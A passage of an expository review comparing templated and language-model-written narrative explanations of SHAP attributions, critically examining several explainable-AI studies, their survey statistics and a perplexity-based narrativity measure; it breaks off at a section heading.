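# Narrative versus templated explanations of model predictions

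## What attributions, templates and narratives each tell the reader

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a model's predictions in terms people can follow. For models that work on tables of data, such as loan applications or school records, it usually produces a list of numbers showing how far each input moved one prediction. Few loan applicants can do much with a list like that, but software can turn it into words in two ways. A *templated explanation* fills the gaps in fixed sentences with names, values and numbers from the list. A *narrative explanation* is connected prose about why the prediction came out as it did, written by a language model that is given the list.

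The European Union's AI Act counts credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk uses. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out that Article 86 of the Act entitles people affected by decisions in these areas to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal often has little other information about the decision, so it matters whether the explanation matches what the model did.

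### How SHAP divides up a prediction

An input to a model is a feature, and a feature attribution is a number for each feature that gives the size and direction of its push on one prediction. The most used method for producing these numbers is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average prediction, which is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the case. It then splits the distance between the base value and the actual prediction among the features:

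prediction = base value + contribution of feature 1 + … + contribution of feature M

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, €10,000 below its average prediction of €310,000. A nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the second-floor location nothing and a ban on cats −€50,000. These four contributions add up to exactly −€10,000, the difference from the average, as SHAP values always do when computed without approximation.

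To find the share of the cat ban, one compares predictions with and without it. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the method borrows a value from some other apartment in the data. Suppose the nearby park and the floor area are already in place. A randomly drawn apartment supplies the floor, and with the cat ban the model predicts €310,000. Now the drawn apartment supplies the rule on cats as well, which happens to be that cats are welcome, and the prediction becomes €320,000. On this draw the ban cost €10,000. Many draws, repeated for every possible group of the other features, give the final figure. In symbols, the contribution of feature i is

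φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all groups of the other features, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S keep their real values. The fraction is a weight. With four features there are eight groups to go through. The empty group and the full group of three each get a weight of 1/4 and the six in between get 1/12 each, so that every group size counts equally.

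Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given treatment of missing features, only one additive split of a prediction among its features meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature matters more regardless of the other features, its contribution must not shrink.

### What the numbers leave out

SHAP values don't put features in a sequence. Lundberg and Lee draw them as a chain of arrows from the base value to the prediction, but the caption warns that the drawing shows a single ordering. Unless the model is linear and the features are independent, the arrows change length when the order changes, and the SHAP values are averages over all possible orderings. *Shapley Values* describes features entering a room in random order, each credited with the average change its arrival brings. A random forest,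 the kind of model in most of the examples below, does run tests in sequence inside each of its decision trees, but that sequence differs from tree to tree and the attributions don't show it.

Attributions also carry no information about causes. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn about this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which is part of the documentation for the SHAP software. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict who would renew. The model predicted a higher chance of renewal for customers who reported more bugs, and SHAP gave bug reports a positive contribution. But in the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering bugs made renewal less likely. The pattern arose from the customer's need for the product, which was not in the model's data. People who need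 a product use it more, report more bugs and renew. The attribution correctly described what the model had learned, but it would have badly misled a company deciding what to do. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the general distinction in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A causal effect concerns what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature, whereas most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference.

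Attributions depend heavily on that reference. *Shapley Values* includes a male penguin to whom a model gives only a 21 per cent chance of being female. When the bird is compared with all the penguins in the data, most of its features point towards male, though bill length points towards female. When it is compared only with others of its species, body weight becomes the main reason for the low figure, even though the penguin and the model are the same. The chapter also warns against reading a positive value as advice, because a positive contribution from income does not imply that a higher income would raise the score.

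An attribution also doesn't give the reason for a feature's effect. Suppose an applicant's age has a contribution of −0.12 in a credit model. This means the model's output for this person is lower, on average, when the model is given their age. The contribution could be the same whether borrowers of that age repaid well in the training data or age stood in for something else.

### One applicant, two texts

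In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) use one applicant from German Credit, a widely used public dataset of loan applications from the 1970s, to contrast two kinds of explanation. They call a text a description if it presents the relevant features as bare facts, and a narrative if it relates the features to one another in a story-like structure. Here are paraphrases of the two texts, next to the attributions behind them. No readers took part, so the comparison covers only content.

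| Attribution | Templated version | Narrative version |
|---|---|---|
| (model's output) | The model predicts good credit risk | The model predicts good credit risk |
| Credit amount, 3,632 EUR: +0.13 | Most important feature, contribution +0.13 | The model starts here, and the amount pushes towards bad risk |
| Age, 22: −0.12 | Second most important, −0.12 | The strongest counterweight, pulling back towards good risk |
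| Housing, rented: −0.04 | Third, −0.04 | Builds on that shift and softens the first worry further |
| Purpose, car: −0.03 | Fourth, −0.03 | A smaller effect in the same favourable direction |
| Sex, female: −0.03 | Fifth, −0.03 | Likewise |
| (no entry) | (nothing) | Together these outweigh the amount, so the result is good risk |

The five contributions add up to −0.09. In the narrative, a positive contribution means a push towards bad risk, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. Cedro and Martens trained their random forest with balanced class weights, which should put its average output near 0.5. If the output is the chance of bad risk, a drop of 0.09 from that average puts it below 0.5 and makes the applicant a good risk, which matches both texts. If it were the chance of good risk, the same drop would make her a bad risk. This doesn't prove that the narrative has the direction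 right, because the example gives neither the base value nor the contributions of the remaining features.

The example is inconsistent in two places. Its caption gives the prediction as high credit risk, but both texts open with good credit risk, which fits the sum of the attributions better. Later in the paper, what is clearly the same applicant appears with the loan's duration listed instead of its purpose, also at −0.03. The two features may be tied, with each list omitting one of them, in which case the total would be −0.12.

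Much of the narrative restates the table. A reader who knows what the signs mean can already see that the amount counts against the applicant, that her age counts for her almost as heavily, and that the other three features help a little. "Strongest counterweight" is a good rewording of the fact that −0.12 is the largest of the negative values. The narrative's conclusion that the other factors outweigh the amount comes from adding up their values and comparing the totals, 0.22 against 0.13, which the template leaves to the reader.

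Other phrases in the narrative have no basis in the attributions. The model is described as one that "starts by looking at" the amount, then sets age "against this starting point", with housing "building on that shift", but there was no starting point. Even the phrase "on its own", used of the amount's push towards bad risk, is slightly inaccurate, since +0.13 is an average over groups that mostly contain other features. The "therefore" in the last sentence also slightly overstates what can be concluded from five numbers, because the outcome depends as well on the base value, the other features and the cut-off between good and bad.

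The narrative doesn't explain why being 22 should count in anyone's favour, which is odd in an example meant to show narratives at their best. It explains the prediction only as a balance between features that push it in opposite directions.

The template can mislead readers, which is worse than being dull. It prints "+0.13" right after "Good Credit Risk" without showing which outcome the plus sign favours, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the size of the loan helped. In the benchmark that Cedro and Martens ran on several systems, the template uses words instead of numbers and is even more misleading. It gives the prediction as good credit risk, then says the credit amount has "a positive influence on the prediction" and age has a negative one. The program has filled every gap correctly, but the applicant will come away with every direction reversed. This happens because SHAP signs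 flip with the choice of outcome, so a push of +0.13 towards bad risk is a push of −0.13 towards good.

Both faults are easy to fix. One fixed rule can print "towards bad risk" wherever the sign is positive, and another can add up each side and report which total is larger. So in this example at least, a better template could offer the useful things that the narrative adds. Only the narrative would still link one feature to the next, and the links here are mostly the invented sequence.

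### Three kinds of addition

A sequence is the least harmful thing a writer can add. It is false for any SHAP explanation, but a reader who believes that the model considered the loan amount first still gets the direction and size of its effect right. However, the reader wrongly pictures the model considering one feature after another, like a loan officer working down a form.

An *added reason* is a statement of why a feature matters that comes from the writer's general knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, call such statements assumptions. In their example, a model predicts whether a football team will win a man-of-the-match award. A narrative might report that the team's many fouls lowered its chances because people do not generally appreciate aggressive play. The attribution table supports the claim that the fouls lowered the team's chances, but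 it cannot confirm or refute the explanation about aggressive play, which comes from the language model.

Some prompts ask for such reasons. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instruct the language model to insert short suggestions as to why a feature could have contributed as it did. The prompt for XAIstories, one of the systems in Cedro and Martens's benchmark, includes the broader instruction "Try to introduce external knowledge that you might have." A language model that has to explain the positive contribution of the bug reports might well write that customers who report problems feel listened to and stay loyal. This sounds sensible but would be wrong in the simulation. A reader has no way to notice the error, because the sentence agrees with every number in the table.

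A reader can catch a contradiction, however, by looking at the table. Van den Bulck and colleagues use the term *plausible falsehood* for a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. In their German Credit model, having no checking account, no known savings, or a credit history labelled "critical" worked in applicants' favour, though most people would expect each to count against them. A language model that follows the common expectation instead of the table will describe these features as drawbacks. Audits of such texts can show how often this happens.

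A single sentence in a narrative can both add a reason and contradict the attributions. For the applicant who wants 3,632 EUR, the XAIstories text presents the large amount as the main factor in a favourable decision, since it "may signal confidence in repayment ability". That reason is invented, and the table shows the amount counting against her. The same text treats her age as a possible worry that other strengths overcame, although age was the strongest factor in her favour. Another system in the benchmark, Explingo Zero-Shot, describes all five features as pushing towards bad risk for an applicant whom the model rated good.

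Some of this may be due to ambiguous instructions rather than the language model's preference for a sensible story. The writing rules that Cedro and Martens print for XAIstories do not specify which outcome a positive value favours, and a language model that has to guess will sometimes guess wrong, as would a human reader of the template. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by supplying SHAP values for one outcome only and telling the language model to phrase every contribution relative to that outcome.

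### Faithful to the table, faithful to the model

"Faithful" can mean here that the text agrees with the attribution table it came from, or that the table is true to the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues check the first by comparing the text's order of importance, direction of each effect and stated feature values with the table. They state that they assume the table itself is correct.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives reasons to doubt it. It describes an imaginary college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student takes up, based on honours status, household (urban or non-urban) and field of study. The decision tree predicts 1 for every honours student, 4 or 7 for other students in the arts, depending on household, and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban household, honours status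 alone determines the prediction of 1. Yet if one works through the formula above, with all combinations of features equally likely, honours status gets a SHAP value of exactly 0, household about +0.08 and field of study −0.5. These values correctly add up to the difference between the prediction of 1 and the average prediction of about 1.42.

A defender of SHAP could reasonably reply that the method is meant to divide up a prediction's distance from an average, not to find which feature fixes the answer. But readers tend to take a ranking of features as a ranking of reasons, and a narrative will encourage that reading. The tree is tiny and was built to make the point, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is in credit models with dozens of features. For broader evidence, Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that ran six attribution methods on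 four tasks. It found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean the same order. When two rankings conflict, at most one can be the right answer to a given question about the model.

A narrative can be faithful to the table without being faithful to the tree, and vice versa. A narrative that gave field of study as the main reason for the student's prediction would pass every check against the table, but it would be wrong about the tree. If a language model wrote honours status instead, as the more plausible reason, the narrative would fail the check even though it described the tree correctly.

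### Story, words and writer

"Narrative versus template" can refer to a difference in form (a connected story or a list), medium (words or a bar chart), or writer (a language model or a set of fixed rules). Each can vary independently of the others. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) uses "narratives" in its subtitle for texts that a language model wrote in at most six bullet points, so their form is close to a list. Stories also don't require a language model, since Ichmoukhamedov and his colleagues wrote 60 by hand, following the same instructions they gave the language models.

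An experiment that compares a SHAP chart with a language model's story changes several things at once. The story has a plot, usually adds reasons, and spares readers from having to read a bar chart. If readers prefer the story, any of these differences might be the cause. Comparing a story with a control condition that has no explanation reveals even less about the effect of form.

A test of narrative form alone would keep the attributions and the writer the same and change only the instructions. Cedro and Martens come close with Explingo, a system in which a language model normally writes a single list-like sentence. They added four rules asking for narrative form and kept the same language model, GPT-4.1. They scored the results with formulas for narrative quality and did not test them on readers, but both texts are available for the applicant above. The plain sentence correctly describes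 the amount as raising "the predicted value" and the other four features as lowering it, but does not explain what the predicted value is. The narrative version makes clear that the issue is credit risk, but it counts her rented home and the length of the loan against her, when both had counted in her favour, and ends by explaining a high-risk rating that she did not receive.

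## SHAPstories, the surveys that favoured narrative over charts

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023; journal version in *Decision Support Systems*, 2025) describes XAIstories, the system that turned a large loan into a point in the applicant's favour in the German Credit example above. The paper also reports four surveys whose results looked very good for narratives. The surveys compared stories with charts of SHAP values, with readers' own guesses or with nothing, and none of them included a template.

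The system uses GPT-4 to write two kinds of narrative. SHAPstories start from a table of SHAP values, and CFstories start from a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision.

### The prompt and one of its stories

To generate a SHAPstory, Martens and colleagues give GPT-4 a description of the dataset and its features, the model's prediction, and the actual outcome, which shows whether the prediction was correct. They also include a short explanation of SHAP, which likens the prediction to a payout shared among players in a game, and a table of every feature with its value and SHAP value. They then ask for a "plausible, fluent story" as to why the model "could have predicted this outcome". They tell GPT-4 to focus on the largest positive and negative SHAP values, explain them along with "potential interactions that fit the story",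 end with a summary, and use at most eight sentences. They chose the summary and the length limit because research on science communication suggests that both can make a narrative more persuasive.

The table gives one number per feature and doesn't separately show how two features act together, so GPT-4 can only guess at the interactions the prompt asks for. As in the German Credit example, the prompt also doesn't explain what positive and negative values mean, though the data scientists in one of the surveys were told that positive values favour passing the course.

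One of the surveyed stories concerns a student whom a random forest gave a 44 per cent chance of passing mathematics, and who did fail. These are the ten features in the story, in order of their weight in the prediction:

| Feature and value | SHAP value (positive favours passing) | Role in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Past class failures: 2 | −0.1529 | Against the student |
| Absences: 22 | −0.0434 | Against |
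| Going out with friends: very high | −0.0279 | Against |
| Health: 1 | +0.0254 | Poor health, which may hurt concentration |
| Workday alcohol: low | −0.0199 | "Moderate" drinking, against |
| Mother's education: higher | +0.0150 | An advantage |
| Romantic relationship: yes | −0.0136 | A distraction |
| Family educational support: no | +0.0125 | Part of a "challenging time" |
| Travel to school: under 15 minutes | +0.0059 | A sign of effort |
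| Extra paid classes: yes | +0.0055 | A sign of effort |

GPT-4 got most of the directions right, including that of the past failures, which outweigh everything else. But it reversed two: poor health and the lack of family support both raised the predicted chance of passing, and the story presents both as problems. It also described the student's low drinking as moderate, which hides the fact that the model counted low drinking against the student, something that seems strange. All three changes make the model look more sensible than it was, and the two reversals are plausible falsehoods in the sense used above. The story also opens with health and mentions the past failures only halfway through, though they weighed six times as much as health.

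A loan example in the paper has a simpler error. The applicant is 27, unemployed and asking for 750 DM for education. He rents, according to the feature list, but GPT-4 wrote that he lives in his own house. It also described the 750 DM as a loan he had recently taken, and his savings of under 100 DM as "significant". It did correctly report the table's surprising result that his good repayment history counted against him. Martens and colleagues call the stories understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed, but do not mention the error about the house.

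They did use GPT-4's first answer every time. This method is fair, and it means nobody picked these examples for their mistakes or lack of them.

### What counted as convincing

The best-known figure comes from a survey of 66 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judged two stories about students or football matches. For each story, they saw the features and their values, the prediction, and whether it was correct, then said whether the story was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction. They said yes in 93.2 per cent of the 132 evaluations.

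These readers never saw the SHAP values, so someone reading about the student with poor health had no way of learning that the model had treated poor health as an advantage. The 93.2 per cent shows only that the stories sounded right to people who knew the features and the outcome. It doesn't measure how well the stories matched the attributions. To test that, the survey needed a control story about the same student, written just as fluently but with some of the directions reversed. The original result would mean very little if 90 per cent of readers had found that version convincing too, but a lot if only 40 per cent had.

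Readers could have caught some errors without the SHAP values, since the list in front of them showed that the student's workday drinking was low. In one of the football stories, GPT-4 inferred a counter-attacking style from a team's "lower" possession of 58 per cent, which was more than its opponent had. But according to Martens and colleagues, the lay readers' main criticism was that the stories covered too few features.

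The form of the question probably also encouraged yes answers a little. Participants could answer yes with one click but were asked to explain a no, and people paid a fixed sum per task have some reason to avoid typing. It is unknown how many answers this changed.

The question also included no comparison, though later accounts describe the result as one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that users found the narratives more convincing than the explanations alone in 93 per cent of cases, but the lay readers had no SHAP explanation to compare the stories with. Of these readers, 79.7 per cent felt more confident in their understanding with the narratives than without, and 87.5 per cent felt they had understood faster, but they had to imagine what it would be like without the narratives.

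Data scientists were less often convinced by the stories. Martens and colleagues recruited 36 of them from their own professional network and showed them the SHAP chart and the full table next to each story. They found the story convincing in 77.8 per cent of 72 evaluations and a valuable addition to the chart in 81.4 per cent. The drop from 93.2 per cent has several possible causes. Seeing the numbers may have made these respondents more critical, but they also had more expertise, received no payment and knew the researchers at least indirectly.

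The data scientists saw less use in the stories for their own work. Only 38.9 per cent felt more confident with them, and 44.4 per cent felt faster. When the same people considered a general audience, the figures rose to 91.7 and 88.9 per cent. They evidently thought the stories were for other people, but the higher figures are data scientists' predictions about lay readers.

The respondents' written comments are more informative than the percentages. Eighteen thought the stories would help explain individual predictions to non-specialists, and one, for example, mentioned wording a rejection to a customer. Six saw little added value because the text mostly repeated the chart. Five objected that the stories rest on assumptions that may be wrong, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". These assumptions are the added reasons defined earlier, such as the suggestion that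 poor health was affecting the student's concentration. Martens and colleagues accept the objection but add that a human who builds a story from an explanation also makes assumptions. They leave the problem to future research. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues later tried to measure how plausible such assumptions are.

### Stories without any explanation behind them

The image survey comes closest to having the missing control. CFstories explain the mistakes of an image classifier. A program divides a photograph into labelled segments, blurs each one in turn and records which blur changes the classifier's answer. In one photograph, the classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud corrected the answer. Given this information, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud's shape and position might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Without it, GPT-4 attributed the mistake to the lighthouse's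 tall silhouette.

Martens and colleagues analysed answers from 82 Mechanical Turk participants, after excluding those who failed an attention check or hadn't understood the task. Each participant looked at six misclassified photographs, wrote a sentence or two on what had gone wrong, and compared this with GPT-4's version. In about half of the cases, both the participant and GPT-4 had information on which segment was responsible, and participants rated GPT-4's story at least as convincing as their own in 75.4 per cent of answers. The figure was 66.8 per cent in the other cases, where neither had this information and GPT-4 was guessing.

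Martens and colleagues found both figures highly significant, but they tested them against 50 per cent, which is too low a baseline. Respondents could choose their own story, choose the other story, or say the two were similar. Two of those three answers count as a success for GPT-4, so people clicking at random would produce 66.7 per cent, almost exactly what the stories without explanation data scored.

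The respondents presumably weren't clicking at random, since they had written usable stories of their own. But "at least as convincing" is a weak test because it includes people who found the two stories similar. When GPT-4 had the counterfactual, the combined results for the separate photographs show that about 39 per cent preferred its story, 36 per cent found the two similar and 25 per cent preferred their own. For the lighthouse, exactly a third gave each answer.

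The 8.6-point difference between the two halves matters more, because it shows what the explanation data contributed. Martens and colleagues don't report a test of it, but a simple comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.035. That is somewhat too low, because the comparison treats six answers from one person as if they came from six people. Knowing the responsible segment probably made the stories a little more convincing, but most of their appeal didn't depend on it.

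This still falls short of a proper false-story control, since the people who judged the guesses were guessing too. Someone who knew about the cloud might have rejected the silhouette story at once. (The silhouette may also have played some part in the error. That blurring the cloud fixes the mistake doesn't prove that nothing else contributed.)

The paper also credits CFstories with a tenfold gain in speed, because people took an average of 68 seconds to write a story and 5 seconds to judge GPT-4's. This compares the time it takes to write a story with the time it takes to read one. GPT-4's sentence about the cloud is 25 words long, so five seconds is barely enough to read it once, let alone compare it with another explanation.

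The abstract of the journal version adds a result for counterfactual stories about tabular data, which over 78 per cent of respondents found convincing.

### A bar chart as the rival, and a chart with text beside it

Two other groups have asked people to rate the same explanations with and without a language model's prose. In *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) ran a small pilot as part of the work that led to the narrative system Explingo. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turn the three largest SHAP contributions for a house price or a student's result into text, using five prompts, and scored the output themselves. They then showed the best-rated narratives and bar charts of the same contributions to 20 people recruited through Prolific.

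Narratives scored higher than charts on every question. On a scale from 1 to 5, "clear and understandable" averaged 4.55 for narratives and 3.57 for charts, and "sufficiently detailed" averaged 4.17 and 2.99. The gap was smallest for understanding how the algorithm works, at 4.44 and 4.07. Overall, twelve people preferred narratives, four preferred charts and four had no preference. With so few people, that split could be due to chance. If the 16 people with a preference had chosen at random, a split at least as lopsided would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

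The selection matters more than the sample size, because the researchers used only their best narratives, so the pilot shows how people respond to a good one. Their scoring scheme also gave top marks for "context-awareness" to texts that suggested causes for a contribution, whether or not those causes were true of the model. Some of the large gap on detail may reflect these added reasons, which a bar chart can't offer and the readers couldn't check.

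The other study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), is much larger and more recent. Its 128 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw seven explanation charts, each once alone and once beside a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The charts ranged from SHAP values for a patient's risk of death to a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Participants always had the chart, so the study doesn't compare text alone with charts. Each text had six labelled parts, including an explanation of how to read the chart, an interpretation of the case and an analogy, rather than being written as a story.

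After each chart, participants rated their agreement with two statements, that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction. With the text, understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, a gain of 0.35, and trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, a gain of 0.26 before rounding. Both ratings rose for all seven charts, although the rise in trust wasn't significant for the job prediction chart. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar results. The gains were slightly larger among the 75 of 128 participants who passed every attention and honesty check, so careless answers don't explain them.

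A guide to reading a complicated chart should make people feel that they understand it better, and the gain was largest for people who rarely used such tools. The gain in trust is harder to interpret, because the prompt told the language model to include accuracy improvements from the source studies where available. The text beside the circuit board, for example, ends by reporting that heatmaps like this one raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. That is a good reason to trust a heatmap, but it has nothing to do with the narration of this one. When participants rated the chart alone, it came without these figures.

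Truss and colleagues find that the rise in felt understanding accounts for almost all of the rise in trust. Each person gave both ratings at the same time, so people who liked the text could also have rated everything a little higher. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create an "illusion" of understanding, and that their results fit this as well as they fit real understanding.

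When the same people rate both formats, as in the pilot by Zytek and colleagues, the ratings are decent evidence of which format they prefer. Preference matters because people who find a chart off-putting may not read it, and an unread explanation is useless however accurate it is. But a rating of understanding measures only how well people feel they understand, and a fluent text that reverses the direction of two features' effects can produce the same feeling as a correct one.

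In their last survey, Martens and colleagues asked people to answer questions using both stories and SHAP plots. Afterwards, 72.1 per cent favoured the stories for speed, but participants had taken 10.6 per cent longer to answer with the stories than with the plots.

### The comprehension test

That survey is the strongest evidence in the paper, because its questions had correct answers. Sixty-eight people took the role of a bank employee and answered four kinds of question about a credit model, each kind once with a SHAPstory and once with a SHAP plot.

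| Task | Correct with story | Correct with plot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% | below 0.001 |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% | 0.029 |
| Pick the statement that matches the story or plot | 67.6% | 61.7% | 0.237 |
| Make the credit decision (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.500 |

The 50-point difference on the summary question is too large to dismiss on statistical grounds, but it is partly due to the task. Every SHAPstory ends with a summary because the prompt asks for one, so people with the story could look for the option closest to its last sentence. People with the plot had to put the reasons into words first.

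A template could have closed much of this gap. Fixed rules can generate a sentence such as "The overdrawn account counted most heavily against the applicant, followed by unemployment", which also puts the reasons into words. So we can't attribute the result to narrative form. The result does show that SHAP plots are a poor way to inform lay people, which makes them a weak baseline.

Each of the eight questions also concerned a different loan applicant. If some applicants were always shown with a story and others always with a plot, part of any difference could arise because one format had easier cases. Easier cases could explain a 16-point difference but could hardly explain a 50-point one.

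The evidence on changing two features is weaker. Of the 68 participants, 44 answered correctly with the story and 33 with the plot. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether stories do better. A two-sided test gives about 0.06. Neither test accounts for the same people having answered both times, and one that did could give stronger or weaker evidence.

It's also unclear how people reached the right answers. A SHAP value doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed. People can still guess that more savings would help an applicant, and a story about financial stability encourages that guess. The guess will usually be right if the model follows common sense, but it would be wrong for a model that favours applicants with no known savings, like the one Van den Bulck and colleagues trained.

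Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time people spent on stories was worthwhile. Each additional second was associated with a small, statistically significant rise in correct answers for stories, but the rise for plots wasn't significant. However, the coefficients are 0.00059 and 0.00061, so the estimated benefit of time was practically the same in both formats. An extra minute, which would double the usual answering time, is associated with only about 4 per cent more correct answers, and people who take longer may simply be more careful.

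On the credit decision, 30 of the 68 respondents agreed with the model in each format. Martens and colleagues take this to mean that people understood the model's reasons and still decided differently. The question may have caused some of the disagreement, since its wording stated that the respondents' bank accepts only clients with above-average, high creditworthiness, which sounds stricter than the model's division into good and bad. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of success, because the model can be wrong. When Marusich and colleagues later scored people's decisions against the true outcomes, narratives made people follow the AI's predictions more often, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

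## The case for narrative and the attempt to measure it

The surveys of SHAPstories can't separate the effect of a story from the effect of putting numbers into words. Cedro and Martens argue that the story itself matters. They say readers can learn from a list of features what influenced a prediction, but not why the prediction came about, because people understand a "why" through connected accounts. Readers who get only the list have to piece that account together themselves. Cedro and Martens also devised seven formulas to measure how narrative a text is, and used them to compare templated explanations directly with ones written by language models, which few studies do. No readers took part, so the scores don't measure how well people understood the texts.

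### Where the argument comes from

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, objected that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuition of what makes a good explanation. Miller argued that the field should build on existing work in philosophy and psychology on how people choose, present and judge explanations. This argument doesn't by itself favor narrative explanations. It may even count against them, since people bring cognitive biases to explanations and can easily accept a text that suits those biases, whether or not it is right.

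The argument for narrative explanations comes from research on reading and from philosophy of science. Cedro and Martens cite evidence that connectives, words such as "therefore" and "although", can shorten reading time and improve memory and comprehension. They also take up Herbert Simon's distinction between describing how something behaves and explaining why it behaves that way. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explains why the planets move as Kepler's laws describe. On this view, a SHAP list is closer to a description than to an explanation.

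Norris, Guilbert and colleagues (2005), in *A Theoretical Framework for Narrative Explanation in Science*, asked what makes a scientific explanation a story. They treat narrative as a matter of degree and think it depends mainly on particular events, past time and agents who act. A passage on how particles of matter combine, which a British proposal for school science had offered as an explanatory story, has none of these. An account of the dinosaurs' last morning in Texas has nearly every element of a story. Primo Levi's tale of a carbon atom that travels from limestone into a vine leaf and then into wine is a borderline case, because an atom has no motives, and Norris and colleagues find that this makes the tale feel much less like a story.

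By these standards, a SHAP table is poor material for a story. The contributions don't happen one after another, and a credit amount, like a carbon atom, doesn't act. A prediction about one applicant is a particular event, but it most resembles another of their examples, a cannonball fired horizontally from 64 feet up at 1,000 feet per second that lands 2,000 feet away. General laws and the starting conditions determine the distance, and the same explanation covers every other shot. Similarly, a trained model is usually a fixed formula that gives the same output for the same inputs.

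Norris and colleagues also looked for evidence that stories help readers. Of 26 experiments that included both narrative and expository texts, 13 clearly favoured narrative, 7 favoured it less clearly and 3 favoured expository text. They call this moderate support, and note that the texts often differed in vocabulary and difficulty as well as in form. Expository prose also differs from a template filled with SHAP values. They list as a benefit that a good narrative can make information more plausible and persuasive. That helps a teacher whose facts are right, but it is a risk when the narrative may contradict the table it is based on.

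Their philosophical sources set a stricter condition than the reading research does. Cedro and Martens quote Wesley Salmon, who wrote that a narrative "must involve events that are causally relevant" to what it explains. Norris and colleagues quote the same passage and add Carl Hempel's view that a sequence of events explains something only if lawlike connections link its stages. In the standard example, a mayor's untreated syphilis explains his later paresis only because syphilis can lead to paresis. Farrell (2024), in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, also uses causal properties to identify the story-like explanations common in fields such as evolutionary history. So joining two events with "because" doesn't explain anything unless there is a real link between them.

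An older, rule-based kind of narrative meets this condition surprisingly well. In 2014 Biran and McKeown proposed "justification narratives" for linear models, which multiply each feature's value by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. Their program compares a feature's effect on a prediction with its average effect in cases of the same class, and uses the comparison to assign the feature a role. A feature that usually supports the prediction strongly, but barely does so in this case, is labelled "missing evidence". The program then uses a fixed sentence to tell the reader that strong evidence would normally be present but is absent here, a contrast it has calculated from the two effects.

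### Four rules and a shuffling test

Cedro and Martens identify four properties of narrative: continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, linguistic fluency and lexical diversity. They turn each into a rule that can go straight into a language model's prompt. In slightly shortened form, a narrative should:

1. follow a clear arc with a beginning, middle and end, and use connectives so that readers see each event in the light of the others;
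2. explicitly identify the underlying cause-effect mechanisms, to clarify why the system made the prediction;
3. explain the prediction fluently, without repetitive, list-like structures;
4. use a varied vocabulary, with an emphasis on active verbs, to express how features influence the prediction.

All seven formulas depend on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token given what came before. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

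PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A text of two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely options at each token. Low perplexity means a text is predictable, and repetitive text is very predictable. For the loan applicant discussed earlier, the template has a perplexity of 4.65 and the story 15.10.

The Continuous Structure Rate measures how much perplexity rises when the sentences change places:

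CSR = (PPL of the shuffled text − PPL of the original) / PPL of the original

Shuffling the story raises its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, so its score is 7.79 / 15.10 = 0.52. The template's perplexity rises from 4.65 to 6.49, so its score is 1.84 / 4.65 = 0.40. Cedro and Martens conclude that order matters more in the story. That is true of the text, at least for the one random shuffle they tried. But a text's order depends partly on phrases that refer to earlier sentences, such as "against this starting point". The template has a few of these too, since "the third most important feature" reads oddly before "the second". A writer who avoided inventing a sequence would produce sentences that readers could rearrange freely, and would therefore get a low score.

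In an appendix, Cedro and Martens concede that relative changes inflate the template's result because its perplexity is so low. They use absolute differences there instead, which widens the stories' lead. On one dataset, reversing the template's sentences even made it more predictable. But the relative measure is probably fairer, because perplexity is an exponential and equal ratios mean equal rises in the average surprise per token (−ln p). The same ratio produces a larger absolute difference in text that was harder to predict from the start. For the loan applicant, the absolute rise in perplexity is about four times as large for the story as for the template (7.79 against 1.84), while average surprise rises by 0.42 for the story and 0.33 for the template.

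### The other six formulas

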